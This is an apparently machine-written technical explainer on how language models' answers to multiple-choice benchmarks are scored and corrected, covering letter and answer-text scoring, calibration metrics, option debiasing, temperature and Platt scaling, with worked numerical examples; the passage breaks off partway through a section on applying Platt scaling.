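# Calibration, option debiasing and contrastive scoring in multiple-choice tests of language models

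## How a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question is scored

A large language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues. One common way to measure what it knows is a multiple-choice benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, each with a few candidate answers (the options) and a key that marks the right one. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, has four options per question and covers 57 subjects. The format is popular largely because it is easy to mark. Free-form answers are harder to mark because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

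A language model produces probabilities for pieces of text, and the evaluator has to turn those into a choice. Researchers often correct the probabilities first, using three kinds of correction. Confidence calibration adjusts them so that answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Option debiasing removes preferences that do not come from the question, such as a preference for the letter A. Contrastive scoring compares two sets of scores and raises an option's score where the main set exceeds the second. The second set may come from a weaker model, another input or an earlier layer of the same model.

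### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. After each token it computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, $z_y$ is the logit of token *y*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as high.

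Evaluators mostly work with the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. It is zero for a token that is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a string of tokens, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, since the two probabilities have the same denominator.

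### Letter scoring and answer-text scoring

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, use a grade-school science question about the Earth's core to illustrate the two usual ways of getting a choice out of these probabilities. Slightly reworded, it looks like this:

| | Letter scoring | Answer-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | What is the Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz Answer: | What is the Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: |
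| Continuations compared | A, B, C, D | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |

In letter scoring, the evaluator runs the model once on the prompt and looks up the log-probability of each of the four letters as the next token. An option's log-probability before any correction is its raw score, and the option with the highest score is the model's choice. The documentation of the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing library from the research group EleutherAI, defines accuracy this way, counting a question as 1 if the highest-scoring option matches the key.

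Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list to make the label and the answer the same token. Letter scoring also ignores every word outside the four letters. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the deliberately silly example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". The model still gets the point if the right letter is more probable than the other three. Evaluators make such cases less likely by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, usually five for MMLU.

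Answer-text scoring, also known as cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator appends one answer, runs the model over the whole text, and reads off the log-probability of each answer token given everything before it. One run per answer is enough, because the model makes a prediction at every position. The raw score is the sum:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

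where the answer *a* has *m* tokens. Suppose "iron" is one token with probability 0.05. Its score is ln 0.05, about −3.00. Suppose "quartz" splits into two tokens, the first with probability 0.02 and the second, given the first, with 0.9. Its score is −3.91 − 0.11, or −4.02. Every further token can only lower the sum, so evaluators often correct for length. Four options can take four runs, where letter scoring takes one.

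Letter scoring, unlike answer-text scoring, works only if the model can connect a letter to the answer beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they measured GPT-3 at 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best variant of answer-text scoring. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, scored 83.0% with letters and only 65.6% with answer texts. A model can also fail almost completely with letters on material it has learned. Biderman and colleagues measured GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, at 72.4% on the ARC-Easy science questions with answer texts and 26.5% with letters, which is about chance level.

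Models learn the multiple-choice format during training. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Its MMLU accuracy under letter scoring stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while answer-text scoring already gave a usable signal. Later in training, letter scoring gave higher accuracy than answer-text scoring.

Answer-text scoring also has a weakness, because the prompt leaves out the other options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question about which item has the greatest mass, with "puppy" as an option. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the ARC questions, and it classified 31% of the harder set, ARC Challenge, as depending on the options in this way. Including the options in the prompt raised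 Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on that set from 64% to 93%. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the format when letters are scored, or questions that make little sense without their options when answer text is scored.

In early 2023 the EleutherAI library used a hybrid method, which listed the options in the prompt but scored each letter together with its full answer text. Hugging Face found that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 48.8% on MMLU with this method and 63.6% when only the letters were scored. The much weaker Falcon-7B did better with the hybrid method, scoring 35.0% against 25.4% with letters alone.

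### Letting the model write its answer

The third way is to have the model generate text and then find the chosen option in it. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, searched each response for the first capital letter followed by a full stop. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option, and if they found neither, they marked the response wrong.

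*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the measured performance of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, depends strongly on the rule used to extract the answer. The score may therefore reflect how well a model follows a format as well as what it knows. However, this method does capture the text a user would read, including answers such as "Zygote".

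### A running example

Now suppose a model has answered the Earth's core question under letter scoring. The numbers are invented. Of the probability for the next token, A gets 0.32, B 0.28, C 0.12 and D 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Dividing each by 0.80, their total, gives probabilities over the four options alone:

| Option | Probability | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.40 | −0.92 |
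| B. iron (right answer) | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| C. magma | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| D. quartz | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The division adds the same amount to every log-probability, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The model's answer is A, but the correct answer is B. The margin between two options is the difference between their raw scores. For A and B it is only 0.13, so any correction that lowers A relative to B by more than that makes the answer right.

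### Two meanings of "calibration"

What kind of correction would that be? The literature is confusing here, because it uses the word "calibration" for two different operations.

The older meaning of calibration concerns confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. In the running example, the model chooses A with a confidence of 0.40. A is wrong, but this is very little evidence that the model is poorly calibrated, because a calibrated model should be wrong on about 60% of the answers it gives with that confidence.

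In its second meaning, calibration corrects for preferences that have nothing to do with the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) uses the word for changing a model's output probabilities so that it classifies more texts correctly. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (2022) describes a procedure that estimates a label's probability when the context gives no information, then divides the label's probability in the real context by that estimate. On the logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction, which *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes as a shift of the log-probability. If the model in the running example tends to favour "A" whatever the question, part of the 0.40 comes from that tendency, and this correction removes it.

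Some papers use "calibration" for both confidence calibration, which matches predicted probability to observed accuracy, and option debiasing, which corrects a model's preference for certain labels. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) defines calibration in the first sense, but then turns to the label-preference method because standard recalibration methods such as Platt scaling need labelled data, which its setting lacks. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, distinguishes the two. It applies two label-preference corrections to a model with very lopsided predictions, and states that its measure of the lopsidedness is not a measure of probabilistic calibration. The distinction matters because a model with no preference for A can still be far too confident.

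### Measuring confidence with ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

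where $B_m$ is the *m*-th of *M* groups and *n* is the number of answers. Take ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each group holds half the answers, and ECE is 0.15. The result depends somewhat on the grouping: Guo and colleagues cut the confidence scale into equal intervals, whereas Plaut and colleagues put the same number of answers in each group.

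AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and the same in 10. Ties count half, so AUROC is 17/24, about 0.71. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average, and AUROC would be 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

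If all ten confidences are instead set to 0.6, the share of answers that are right, ECE drops to zero. But AUROC is 0.5, because the confidences no longer show which answers to trust. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with AUROC for this reason. Plaut and colleagues give the opposite case, a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if half its answers are right, its ECE is 0.45.

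Real models show the same split. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions, using the probability of the letter the model wrote as its confidence. More accurate models had clearly higher AUROC (correlation 0.83), but accuracy was not significantly correlated with calibration error (−0.21). Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. The split also appears when models are trained to give better confidence. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method in *CALIBER* (2026) had the lowest ECE on all four benchmarks, but the best or tied-best AUROC on only two.

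### Where evaluators still read option scores in 2026

Option scores remain standard for base models, which have learned only to continue text and may not follow an instruction to answer with a letter. They are also standard for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, used such scores to track 26 small models in four languages. Option scores are useful partly because the probability of the right answer can rise steadily for a long time before it exceeds the probabilities of the other options, and accuracy does not reflect this progress.

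Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make their scores available, but closed models often don't. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, therefore ranks options by log-probability for open-weight models and uses written answers for closed ones. Access varies by provider and model. When *MORABLES* (2025) tested moral reasoning with fables, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, which in practice included the option letters. The interfaces for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models in the study offered nothing comparable.

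Researchers also use scores when a model judges other texts. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options. The analysis excluded conditions in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answers together. Scores can also contain information that is missing from a written reply. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied four models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. For all four, the probabilities of five confidence labels separated right from wrong answers better than a confidence the model wrote as a number.

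Reasoning models are now mostly scored on their written answers. The letter comes after a long chain of thought, and its probability depends on what that chain contains. An evaluator can force an immediate answer, as *Represented but misread* does by closing the reasoning block while it is still empty, but the score then describes the model without its reasoning. An evaluator who has only the written letter can still reorder the options and ask again, but can't use corrections that subtract from a log-probability.

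## When a correction can change the chosen option

In the running example, the model chooses A by a margin of 0.13 over B, the correct answer. A correction's mathematical form determines whether it can change the choice to B. The table shows the results of applying five simple corrections to the raw scores.

| Correction | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.92 | −1.05 | −1.90 | −2.30 | A |
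| Divide every score by 2 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.95 | −1.15 | A |
| Subtract 0.10 from A | −1.02 | −1.05 | −1.90 | −2.30 | A |
| Subtract 0.20 from A | −1.12 | −1.05 | −1.90 | −2.30 | B |
| Multiply A's score by 1.2 | −1.10 | −1.05 | −1.90 | −2.30 | B |
| Multiply every score by −1 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.30 | D |

### The same function for every option

If an evaluator puts every option's score through the same strictly increasing function, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output, the options stay in the same order. For example, dividing every score by 2 changes the probabilities from 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 to about 0.33, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.16, so the model is less confident in A but still chooses it. This is temperature scaling, in which the evaluator divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature, usually fitted on questions with known answers. A temperature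 above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, define order preservation with a condition on every pair of options *i* and *j*:

$$z_i \ge z_j \iff \Phi(z)_i \ge \Phi(z)_j$$

Here *z* is the list of scores for one question and Φ is the correction. The condition applies to the full ranking of the options, not only the top one, so a correction that swapped C and D in the running example would violate it without changing accuracy. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) states that ties must also be preserved and that the top two or top three options stay the same.

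A correction that is not strictly increasing can change the chosen option. Histogram binning, an older calibration method, replaces all the probabilities in an interval with a single value, so two options in the same interval become tied. In Zhan and Shen's experiments with image classifiers, where the possible classes correspond to the options, binning raised the error rate from 20.78% to 22.22% on the CIFAR-100 test and from 17.74% to 19.86% on ImageNet.

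The condition only compares options within one question, so each question can have its own increasing function. Zhan and Shen use this freedom to treat confident and undecided cases differently. Their function is

$$f_v(u) = \alpha\,\bigl(u + h(u; v)\bigr)$$

where *u* is an option's score, *v* summarises all the scores for that question, and α is a positive constant. The term *h* is a small neural network, and the method limits its weights so that its output always changes by less than *u* does. Even where *h* falls as *u* rises, the sum therefore still rises. On CIFAR-100 this brought ECE down to 1.89%, against 3.43% for the best competing method, without changing a single choice.

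Other methods encourage an increasing function during fitting but don't enforce it. When Zhan and Shen fitted one of these, InvLT, ten times on ImageNet, four of the fitted functions decreased over ranges containing 32% to 55% of the test scores. Accuracy and calibration error didn't reveal the problem, so an evaluator who relies on order preservation should check directly that the fitted function is increasing.

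A correction that preserves the order of the options also leaves wrong choices uncorrected. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another, then rescaled the saved scores for "Yes" and "No" with a range of temperatures. For Gemma-31B, ECE fell as the temperature rose, but every answer stayed the same, including the mistaken ones.

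### A separate offset for each option

Now suppose the evaluator adds a different number, or offset, to each option's score. Write $s_i$ for the raw score of option *i* and $b_i$ for its offset. Option *j* overtakes option *i* exactly when

$$b_j - b_i > s_i - s_j$$

The right-hand side is the margin. A leads B by 0.13, so subtracting 0.10 from A's score leaves A ahead, but subtracting 0.20 puts B ahead. Equal offsets cancel out. An option must overtake all the others to be chosen, so C would need an offset at least 0.98 higher than A's and 0.85 higher than B's.

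An evaluator can also check the condition using probabilities, dividing instead of subtracting. A's probability of 0.40 is about 1.14 times B's 0.35. If the evaluator estimates that the model gives the label "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.25 whatever the question, dividing by these label priors changes the choice to B, because their ratio is 1.2, which is more than 1.14. With estimates of 0.28 and 0.25, the ratio is only 1.12, and A remains the choice. A small error in the estimates can therefore change which option is chosen when the two options' probabilities are close.

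An offset applied to a whole benchmark can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Subtracting 0.20 from A's score on every question changes the choice only where A leads by less than 0.20. Accuracy improves only if the newly chosen options are right more often on those questions than A was. If the offsets come from a second model's scores, they differ from question to question, but a choice still changes only when the offsets more than cancel the leading option's lead over another option.

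Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) studied corrections to models that label every pixel of a street scene or every point of a brain scan. Pictures in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* show that, after a correction that could reorder the labels, the changed points lay mostly along the edges of objects and tumours, where the leading labels had similar scores.

Temperature scaling can't change the choice by itself, but it can affect whether an offset does. Dividing the running example's scores by 2 halves the margin between A and B to about 0.07. If the evaluator then subtracts 0.10 from A, the choice becomes B, although the same offset wouldn't change the choice if applied to the original scores. Anyone who combines the two corrections has to report their order as well as their sizes.

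### A separate slope for each option

Multiplying each option's score by its own number, or slope, can also reorder the options. In the table, a slope of 1.2 for A and 1 for the rest makes B the choice, because log-probabilities are negative and multiplying A's by 1.2 lowers it. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length is also such a correction, since answers of different lengths get different slopes.

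When an evaluator applies separate slopes to logits, adding the same number to every logit can change the chosen option. It doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax function depends only on differences between logits. In the running example, adding 10 to all four scores gives A 9.08 and B 8.95. Multiplying A's score by 1.2 now raises it to 10.90, so A wins, whereas the same slopes chose B before the addition. Kirscher and colleagues show that slopes avoid this problem only if they are all equal. One remedy they use is to work with log-probabilities, which have a fixed zero point.

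In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about a correction with a separate slope and offset for every token in the vocabulary. Such a correction can change the ranking of the tokens, while a single temperature preserves it.

A negative slope shared by all the options reverses their order, so the lowest-scoring option, D, becomes the chosen option. A shared slope of zero makes every option tie. Temperature scaling rules out both because T must be positive.

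### Why only temperature scaling is left

Offsets and slopes are both special cases of an affine correction. In the general form, each corrected score can depend on the scores of all the options:

$$\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

For four options, *W* is a table of 16 numbers and *b* is a list of 4. The entry $w_{AB}$ is the weight of B's original score in A's corrected score. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if an affine correction leaves the choice unchanged for every possible set of scores, its 20 numbers have the same effect as the single number used in temperature scaling.

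The proof is short. It treats all the options tied for the top score as the choice, and it tries out a few simple sets of scores:

1. Give every option a score of 0. All four tie, so they have to tie after the correction as well. The corrected scores are now just the offsets in *b*, so the offsets must all be equal.
2. Give A, B and C a score of 1 and D a score of 0. A and C tie for the top and must still tie afterwards. Now lower B's score to 0. A and C must tie again. Only B's contribution has gone, so B must have contributed equally to A and C, which means $w_{AB} = w_{CB}$. Repeating this with other options shows that each option's score adds the same amount to the corrected score of every other option.
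3. Give every option a score of 1. They must all tie, which is possible only if each option's score counts for more in its own corrected score than in the others' by the same amount, β.
4. Give A alone a score of 1. A must come out on top, so β is positive.

Every corrected score is therefore β times the original score, plus a quantity that is the same for all the options:

$$Wz + b = \beta z + (\alpha^{\top} z + \gamma)\,\mathbf{1}$$

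In this formula, α lists the amounts that each option's score adds to the others, γ is the common offset, and **1** is a list of ones. The softmax function cancels anything added equally to all the options, leaving softmax(β*z*), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β. Step 2 needs at least three options, so Mattei and Loureiro treat the two-option case separately and get the same result. Kirscher and colleagues reach this result geometrically, by looking at the region of possible scores in which each option ranks first.

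The theorem covers every possible set of scores. A correction with separate offsets may leave every choice in a particular benchmark unchanged because the margins are all too large for the offsets to reverse, but it will change the choice for some other scores. A more flexible correction that guarantees the same top option therefore cannot be a single affine function. Zhan and Shen use curved functions instead. Kirscher and colleagues fit a separate affine correction for each possible top option, apply the one that matches the current top option, and constrain it to keep that option on top.

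Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling, which preserves the chosen option, for very accurate classifiers, since a more flexible correction could make them less accurate. This advice assumes that the original choices can be trusted. If a model picks A partly because it is biased toward that letter, an order-preserving correction can lower its confidence in A but can't change the choice to B. To correct such a bias, option debiasing must be able to reorder the options.

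### Rankings of options, questions and models

Order preservation refers to the ranking of options within a question. Evaluators also rank questions by the model's confidence, for instance to decide which answers a person should check, and rank models by benchmark score. A correction can preserve one of these rankings and change another.

Take two questions with four options each. On question 1 the top option leads each of the others by 1. On question 2 it leads the runner-up by only 0.2 and the other two by 5. If the gaps are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the confidence in the top option is

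$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_1/T} + e^{-g_2/T} + e^{-g_3/T}}$$

| | Gaps | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.475 | 0.948 |
| Question 2 | 0.2, 5, 5 | 0.546 | 0.690 |

Neither choice changes, but the model is more confident on question 2 at the higher temperature and on question 1 at the lower one. At T = 1, the three rival options on question 1 together have more probability than the single close rival on question 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 multiplies every gap by four. The gaps on question 1 become 4, which leaves those rivals with very little probability, while the gap on question 2 becomes only 0.8, so its rival keeps a substantial share. If the model is right on question 2 and wrong on question 1, lowering the temperature reduces AUROC for this pair from 1 to 0.

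As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking of questions comes to depend only on the gap between the top two scores. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top score exceeds the average. The scores have no natural scale that would determine which ranking to use. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that rescaling a model's scores can make its confidence look better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, without affecting its accuracy.

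With only two options, there is a single gap between their scores, and a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that temperature scaling then preserves the order of questions by confidence. This fits the yes-or-no results in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, where AUROC hardly changed.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the ranking of samples by confidence, as the example above shows. Some papers extend the two-option result too far. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which uses factual questions with four options, states that AUROC is invariant to temperature scaling. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, say that neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling alters the ranking.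 For Platt scaling as they use it, this is true if the fitted slope is positive, because each answer's confidence is then an increasing function of one number, the average logit of its tokens.

Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence, but the effect is probably small at the temperatures evaluators normally fit. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a drastic rescaling, with a temperature of about 15, lowered average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789 in classifiers trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual training algorithm. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested ordinary temperature scaling on three image classifiers. It consistently improved ECE but left the models about as far as before from a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

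Evaluators can also use the effect on purpose. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) chooses the temperature that ranks the questions best, instead of the one that gives the most accurate probabilities. It also notes that temperature does not change the ranking if the evaluator measures confidence by the top logit or by its margin over the second-highest. The margin is therefore convenient for comparing results across papers that used different temperatures.

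Other corrections can damage the ranking of questions by confidence without changing any chosen option. If an evaluator applies histogram binning only to the confidence in the chosen option, all the questions in one bin end up with the same confidence. Selecting among those questions is then effectively random, as Rabanser and Papernot explain. Applying a negative slope to that confidence would be worse, because it would put the least trustworthy answers first.

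If each model's correction preserves the order of its options, the models' accuracies and their ranking stay the same, even if every model has its own temperature. Offsets, however, can change the ranking. Suppose one model scores 62% and another 60%, and only the second has a strong preference for A. If removing that preference raises the second model's score to 65%, it moves ahead of the first.

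Temperature can still reorder models on measures other than accuracy, such as the average probability of the right answer. Suppose two models answer the same two yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, an average of 0.65. The second gives them 0.65 and 0.60, an average of 0.625. At a temperature of 0.25, the averages become 0.58 and 0.88, which puts the second model ahead. Accuracy stays at 50% for the first model and 100% for the second.

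### Temperature applied token by token

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator rescales one score per option. Text-generation software instead applies temperature by dividing the logits by T and recomputing the probabilities at every token. The two procedures can rank answers of several tokens differently, but they rank letters in the same order because each letter is a single token and all the letters follow the same prompt.

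Suppose there are two possible tokens at each step. Answer X has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, and answer Y has 0.4 and 0.85. At a temperature of 1, X leads by 0.36 to 0.34. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so that the two possibilities at each step again add up to 1:

| | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at T = 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
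| Y at T = 1 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.340 |
| X at T = 2 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.303 |
| Y at T = 2 | 0.449 | 0.704 | 0.317 |

Y is now ahead, although at each step the more likely token is still the more likely one. The repeated rescaling causes the change. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. With α = 1/T, the new probability of an answer *x* with *m* tokens is

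$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_{t=1}^{m} Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token *t* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The top of the fraction keeps the answers in order. In the example it is 0.600 for X and 0.583 for Y. But $Z_t$ depends on the tokens that came before. At the second step it is 1.407 after X's first token and 1.309 after Y's, so X's score is divided by a larger number and X loses its lead.

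Low temperatures have the opposite effect. At T = 0.5, X's lead grows to 0.479 against 0.298, or about 1.6 to 1, whereas squaring the whole-answer probabilities would give a ratio of only 1.12 to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that applying a low temperature token by token tends to favour tokens with several fairly unlikely continuations, while sharpening whole answers tends to favour tokens with a few very likely ones.

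Generation software applies temperature token by token because rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would mean adding up a term for every possible text. This is impractical, since Mattei and Loureiro note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. An evaluator scoring four fixed answers doesn't have this problem. They can add up each answer's log-probabilities at a temperature of 1 and divide the four totals by T, which keeps the answers in the same order. If the software has already applied a different temperature at each token, the order may depend on that temperature.

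## Platt scaling and temperature scaling

A correction that can't change which option the model chooses can still change how much an evaluator trusts that choice. In the running example, the model chooses A with a probability of 0.40, but the evaluator can't tell from that number alone whether 40% of such answers are right. The evaluator therefore collects questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, and fits a curve that maps confidence to accuracy. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are the most common curves.

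### Platt's formula and its two parameters

Platt (1999) devised the method for support vector machines, which are classifiers that give each input a score of any size instead of a probability. Platt trained the classifier first and then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps scores to probabilities. For an answer with score *s*, the formula is

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

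where *a* is the slope and *b* the intercept. If the evaluator starts from a probability *p*, the score is usually its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at *p* = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave *p* as it was. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a negative intercept lowers all of them.

To fit the two numbers, the evaluator needs a set of answers marked right or wrong. As Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, set out the procedure, it minimises

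$$-\sum_i \bigl[t_i \ln p_i + (1 - t_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\bigr]$$

where $p_i$ is the corrected probability for answer *i* and $t_i$ is its target. The obvious targets are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Platt used slightly softer values, $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and $1/(N_- + 2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the right and wrong answers. With 120 right and 80 wrong, the targets are 0.992 and 0.012. Without this softening, the slope would grow without limit whenever every right answer had a higher score than every wrong one.

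At the minimum, two conditions hold:

$$\sum_i (t_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i s_i\,(t_i - p_i) = 0$$

The first makes the average corrected confidence equal to the average target, which is almost exactly the model's accuracy on the calibration questions. The second means the remaining errors have no linear trend with the score. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is convex, so any minimum a fitting program finds is the global one. They also found a bug in Platt's original pseudo-code and numerical problems that caused an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one data set.

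### Why a sigmoid?

There is a simple case in which Platt's formula is exactly right. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, derives it from two normal distributions. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_1$, the scores of wrong answers have mean $\mu_0$, and both have variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with score *s* is right are

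$$\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \frac{(s - \mu_0)^2 - (s - \mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying out the squares gives one $s^2$ with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. They cancel because the variances are equal, and what remains is a straight line in *s*:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}}_{a}\,s \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mu_0^2 - \mu_1^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}}_{b}$$

Converting these log-odds to a probability gives Platt's formula. (Kweon prints the intercept with the opposite sign, but the algebra gives the sign shown above.) The slope is steeper when the two groups of scores are further apart or less spread out.

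For example, suppose right answers have a mean score of 2, wrong answers have a mean of 1, the variance is 1, and 60% of answers are right. The slope is 1 and the intercept is −1.5 + 0.41 = −1.09. A score of 1.5, halfway between the means, is equally likely for right and wrong answers, so the formula returns 0.60, the overall accuracy. A score of 2 gives 0.71.

If the variances differ, the squared term stays, and the estimated probability that an answer is correct can fall as its score rises. For example, when wrong answers have the wider spread, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a wrong answer. Kweon keeps the squared term for recommender systems, where the many items a user dislikes vary more than the few they like, and constrains the fit so that the curve still rises. Two exponential distributions also lead to Platt's formula, so the scores don't have to be normal. An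 evaluator can fit the sigmoid to any scores, but has to check on new questions whether it describes them well.

### Temperature scaling, vector scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every option's score by a number T. A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made it the standard calibration method for neural networks. The evaluator usually chooses the T that gives the right answers the highest average log-probability on the calibration questions.

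Some studies have only one number per answer, such as a confidence the model writes down, and apply temperature scaling by dividing that number's log-odds by T. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. It can move a probability in the opposite direction from the usual version. At T = 2, the usual version lowers A's probability in the running example from 0.40 to 0.33, because it pulls the probabilities of all four options towards 0.25. The single-number version raises it to 0.45, because it pulls every probability towards 0.5.

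Vector scaling gives each option its own slope and offset, so four options require eight parameters. The names of these methods are not used consistently. For example, Lamb and colleagues use "Platt scaling" for vector scaling applied to each token, which requires 256,000 parameters for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the best function that never decreases, which is a staircase. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gets 50, 70, 60 and 90 of them right. The answers at 0.8 were right less often than those at 0.7, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both a confidence of 0.65, which ties answers that the model had ranked differently. If an evaluator applied such a staircase to every option and 0.35 and 0.40 fell on the same step, A and B would tie in the running example,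 and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties.

### Three ways to apply Platt scaling to a multiple-choice question

"We applied Platt scaling" can refer to three procedures, only one of which can change the model's choice. The table shows two of them applied to the running example.

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.100 | A |
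| Log-odds | −0.41 | −0.62 | −1.73 | −2.20 | A |
| Slope 0.8 and intercept −0.2 for all | 0.372 | 0.333 | 0.170 | 0.124 | A |
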